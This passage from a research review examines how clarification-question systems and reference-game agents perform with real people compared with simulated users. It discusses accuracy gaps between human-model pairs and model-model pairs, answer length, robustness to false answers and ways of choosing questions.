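Over 560 games, people needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitation-trained answerer and 7.19 with the other, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.44). Lee and colleagues cited this result as a drop in the score with human partners, but the data show no reliable change in either direction. People also gave the two versions similar ratings for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

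The researchers also had programs ask the questions in the same game:

| Questioner | Guesses, imitation-trained answerer | Guesses, answerer with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitation-trained program | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Program with reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Changing the answerer made little difference when both partners were programs, either. Nearly all the improvement came from the questioner program, which the person replaced, so the study doesn't show that better questioning programs fail with people. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggested testing those programs next with a person as the answerer.

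The programs also found the picture in fewer guesses than people did, perhaps because they had learned from the same conversations as the answerer. About 23% of people who began a set of ten games did not finish, and the analysis excluded their games, so the results describe the more patient players.

### People and models matching pictures

Zeng and colleagues tested every pairing of people and GPT-5.2 in their basket-matching task. The director described twelve baskets in order, the matcher picked them out from a larger set, and both could write as much as they liked. The 89 pairs played four rounds with the same baskets. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with ten tangram figures and GPT-5. Partners swapped roles after every figure and saw whether each choice was right. The director could send only one message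 per figure, and the matcher could not ask questions.

| Director and matcher | Baskets, first round | Baskets, average change per round | Tangrams, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 80% | +4.0 points | 81% to 93% |
| Model and person | 85% | −15.3 points | 54% to about 70% (roles alternated) |
| Person and model | lowest of the four | −1.1 points | (same pairs as above) |
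| Model and model | 92% | −5.3 points | 56% to 99% |

Pairs of models got worse with practice in the basket task but became almost perfect in the tangram task. In both studies, though, a person and a model did much worse together than two people. GPT-5 matched nearly every tangram with a copy of itself but only about 70% with a person, even though the figures and rules were the same. A success rate from self-play can therefore greatly overstate how well a model will do with a person.

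The descriptions also differed in length. Two people used 20 words per tangram at first and 6 by the end, while two models went from 58 to 56. In the basket task, pairs of models wrote about 1,355 words in the first round and 1,384 in the last. Their first-round total was roughly three times that of pairs of people.

Model matchers asked far more questions than they needed to, although Zeng and colleagues give no count. In some sessions, the model ended every turn with a request for confirmation. One person described a basket as a front-facing rabbit with red eyes, which was enough to identify it, but the model still asked whether it was the one with little feet. The instructions probably encouraged this, because they required the model to draft a short question before each reply, either to separate two candidates or to confirm its choice. Even when the director gave a suitable answer, the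 model sometimes chose the wrong basket.

In one game with a human matcher and the model as director, two baskets fitted the model's description, and the matcher found the right one by asking about the band below the rim. Two rounds later, the model described the wrong basket, and the matcher placed it. A clarification question can't easily expose such a mistake, because the description was clear and only the director knew the correct order. Some matchers seemed to stop asking questions once they realised how poor their partner was. On a five-point scale, people's average ratings were between 4.25 and 4.88 for human partners and between 2.12 and 3.18 for the model.

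Differences in how people and models describe things explain part of the gap. Jones and colleagues found that 68% of the descriptions people gave each other relied on an analogy, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% of those models gave each other, which mostly listed shapes. In a second experiment, they told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its messages over time. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was a person. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of two people working together.

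Members of both teams then tried to explain why the studies had disagreed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Half the pairs received the general advice to be concise but informative, and the other half were told to use as few words as possible, down to one or two in later rounds. The explicit instruction cut the number of words by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5, while the general advice led to only modest reductions over the rounds.

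The researchers conclude that prompting style explains the conflicting results. It does explain when models shorten their descriptions, but the original studies hardly disagreed about that, since GPT-5 did not shorten its descriptions under the default instructions either. They disagreed more about accuracy, which was high in the new games with both kinds of prompt. One possible reason is that the models now received the pictures and feedback from all earlier rounds, as in the tangram study, whereas in the first basket study they saw only the current round's picture. The researchers did not test this explanation. No people took part, so the poor results of mixed pairs remain unexplained.

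### CLARA: asking how to tidy a desk

Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, asked people to judge a system that generates clarification questions about their vague requests. It is separate from an earlier system of the same name that sorts commands to robots. The system takes a photograph and a request such as "tidy the desk up". A version of Llama 3.2 generates questions about where things should go, for example whether the books belong on the shelf. An image generator then produces a picture of the finished scene for the user to check, but no robot moves anything. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the work dates from early 2025 and the models are old.

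Six people tried three systems on three scenes and rated them from 1 to 5:

| System | Matches my intention | Keeps the furniture unchanged | Satisfied with the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no questions | 1.40 | 3.00 | 1.30 |
| CLARA's questions, Gemini's image | 2.97 | 3.60 | 3.17 |
| CLARA's questions and image | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.37 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because Gemini produced the image in both. The difference in the first column is large, but even the systems that asked questions scored just under 3, the midpoint of the scale. The ratings are only weak evidence, because they come from six people who could see which systems asked questions. Bekris and colleagues also did not let people describe everything they wanted at the start, which might have worked as well as a dialogue.

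### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users tend to give longer answers than people do. In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran AIUTA, the agent that searches homes for one particular object, with a newer model playing the user. The simulated user's answers averaged about 90 tokens. The researchers also asked 20 people open-ended questions, and 89% of their answers, which were in Korean, had three words or fewer. A person asked what the cabinet looks like may just say "white", while the simulated user also describes the handles, the wall and nearby objects.

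Research on text-based customer service has found similar differences. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated users were wordier and more polite than real customers, volunteered all the relevant information at the start and put up with the program's mistakes. Programs completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that the user was the main cause of failure in 62.2% of failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. Results also varied between groups of people, which a single simulated user can't reproduce. The rate at which programs took the right action with the wrong details ranged from 23.2% to 45.8% and was highest with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

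Programs can also be trained without examples of people's mistakes. GuessWhat?! includes games where people picked the wrong object, but according to *Pointing out Human Answer Mistakes in a Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2023), researchers had not used them in ordinary work on visual dialogue. The paper selects 365 of these failed games so that a questioning program can learn to notice and point out a person's wrong answers. The usual answering program also makes many mistakes, and a later version in *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations* (2021) was right only 82.2% of the time. However, a questioner can learn one program's habits, as Answerer in Questioner's Mind did, while each new person makes different mistakes.

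### Deliberately wrong answers

Kwon and colleagues also tested their own system, ProCompNav, after replacing a share of the simulated user's answers with "I don't know" or with false answers. ProCompNav first explores a home and collects about five objects of the requested kind. It then looks for a feature that only some of them have, asks whether the target has it, and discards the objects that don't fit the answer. The table gives success rates over 831 searches.

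| System | Normal answers | 20% "I don't know" | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUTA, judges each object as it finds it | 10.5% | 12.4% | 11.3% |
| Collects objects, asks open questions about each | 17.5% | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| ProCompNav, yes-or-no questions | 23.7% | 21.2% | 17.1% |

False answers reduced ProCompNav's lead over the second system from 6.2 points to 0.2. A drop of about this size is expected from a system that never reconsiders a discarded object. ProCompNav asked an average of 2.2 questions per search. With an 80% chance that each answer is true, the chance that all of them are true is roughly 0.8^2.2, or 61%. If every false answer made the search fail, success would fall to about 14.5%. "I don't know" answers did less harm, as in the earlier calculation for the cups, because ProCompNav could ask about something else, and it asked 2.8 questions instead of 2.2.

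The other two systems are probably less robust to false answers than they appear. The false answers they received changed only the detail in question and left the rest of a long description intact. People who answer in three words would not give the systems that extra information to rely on.

Some answers are neither clearly true nor clearly false. ProCompNav discarded the target in 134 of the normal searches. In 35 of these, the simulated user's answer differed from that of another model that checked the pictures afterwards. Some of these disagreements were about judgements on which two people might also differ, such as whether a shade counts as light brown.

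### Questions that people find easy to answer

Kwon and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, all 20 people preferred yes-or-no questions to open-ended ones, and they answered them in a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds for open-ended questions. In the second, 14 of 20 people preferred to answer all the questions together after the robot had explored, rather than one at a time during the search, but a majority that small could be due to chance.

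The subject of the question also matters. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) showed online workers photographs of similar objects, such as several books, with a request for one of them. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote three questions about each scene, the workers answered them, and the model used each answer to find the target. A single well-chosen question was enough for each scene.

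- When the model could ask anything, it found the target 79.4% of the time. Its questions were often long and mentioned several objects.
- When it had to choose one feature to ask about, it found the target 73.7% of the time.
- When a program chose the feature with the highest information gain, the model found the target 88.5% of the time. Workers also rated these questions the easiest to answer.

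If several features had the same information gain, the program chose the one that people remember best. To find out which features people remember best, Terashima and colleagues had 1,200 people look at an object, close the picture and rank its features. Printed text came first for books and drinks, colour came first for cups, and size came last for all six kinds of object. Size is one of the three properties the robot in Ask-to-Act can ask about. Such a question may be harder for a user who has to remember the cups from another room than for one who can see them.

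The researchers did not test information gain without the memory ranking, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed. Their program's questions also tended to list the options, as in "the red, orange or white one?", which may have helped by itself. With these questions and a complete list of candidates, the model still missed the target in more than 10% of cases.

### Checks of simulated answerers against people

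Some researchers have checked whether their simulated answerers give the same results as people. Zorzi and colleagues had people answer the questions in QAsk-Nav, the test that scores questions separately from navigation. With the most detailed descriptions, Gemini-3-flash made 94% of its decisions correctly when people answered and 96% when VLMs did. The scores were also similar with vaguer descriptions. People took 4 to 15 seconds to reply, while a VLM could reply in 2. The navigation model that Huang and colleagues trained also did about equally well with human partners and with a program.

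These checks support using simulated answerers to compare questioners under the same conditions. But the people in QAsk-Nav could see a picture of the target and were expected to answer every question. A user at home may be relying on memory of the object, or may ignore the question. Gemini-3-flash was also by far the best questioner in that test, and a weaker one might have more trouble with short or odd replies.

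Replacing one program with another is a weaker check than using a live human partner, because two programs can agree and still both answer more questions, and at greater length, than a person would. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), a guessing game about the physical properties of objects, compares candidate answering programs with human labels on 300 questions. The chosen program, Qwen3-14B, made most of its mistakes on size comparisons, such as whether something is larger than a shoebox. Using GPT-5 as the answerer instead changed success rates by at most 2.6 points.

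### Earlier results that depend on the answerer

The navigation results that rely on long answers are the most doubtful. SAIN's large gain from a single question, for example, would probably shrink if a person answered only "white".

The nearly perfect scores in the shopping game depend on a customer who never answers wrongly. BACE's candidate tracker, like ProCompNav, permanently removes any candidate that an answer rules out. If one answer in ten were wrong, the right object would still be a candidate after three questions in only 73% of games. A system for real customers would have to keep unlikely candidates, as the robot arm's attribute planner does.

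Comparing systems by the number of questions they ask can also be misleading. Most of the studies count open and yes-or-no questions equally, but people took more than three times as long to answer the open ones. A system that asks two yes-or-no questions may therefore take less of the user's time than one that asks a single open question.

Asking can help even when some answers are wrong or misheard. If two cups are equally likely to be the one the user wants, an answer that is right 80% of the time raises the chance of bringing the right cup from 50% to 80%. Whitney and colleagues' robot was also more accurate in the harder layout when it asked live users, even though it sometimes misheard them.
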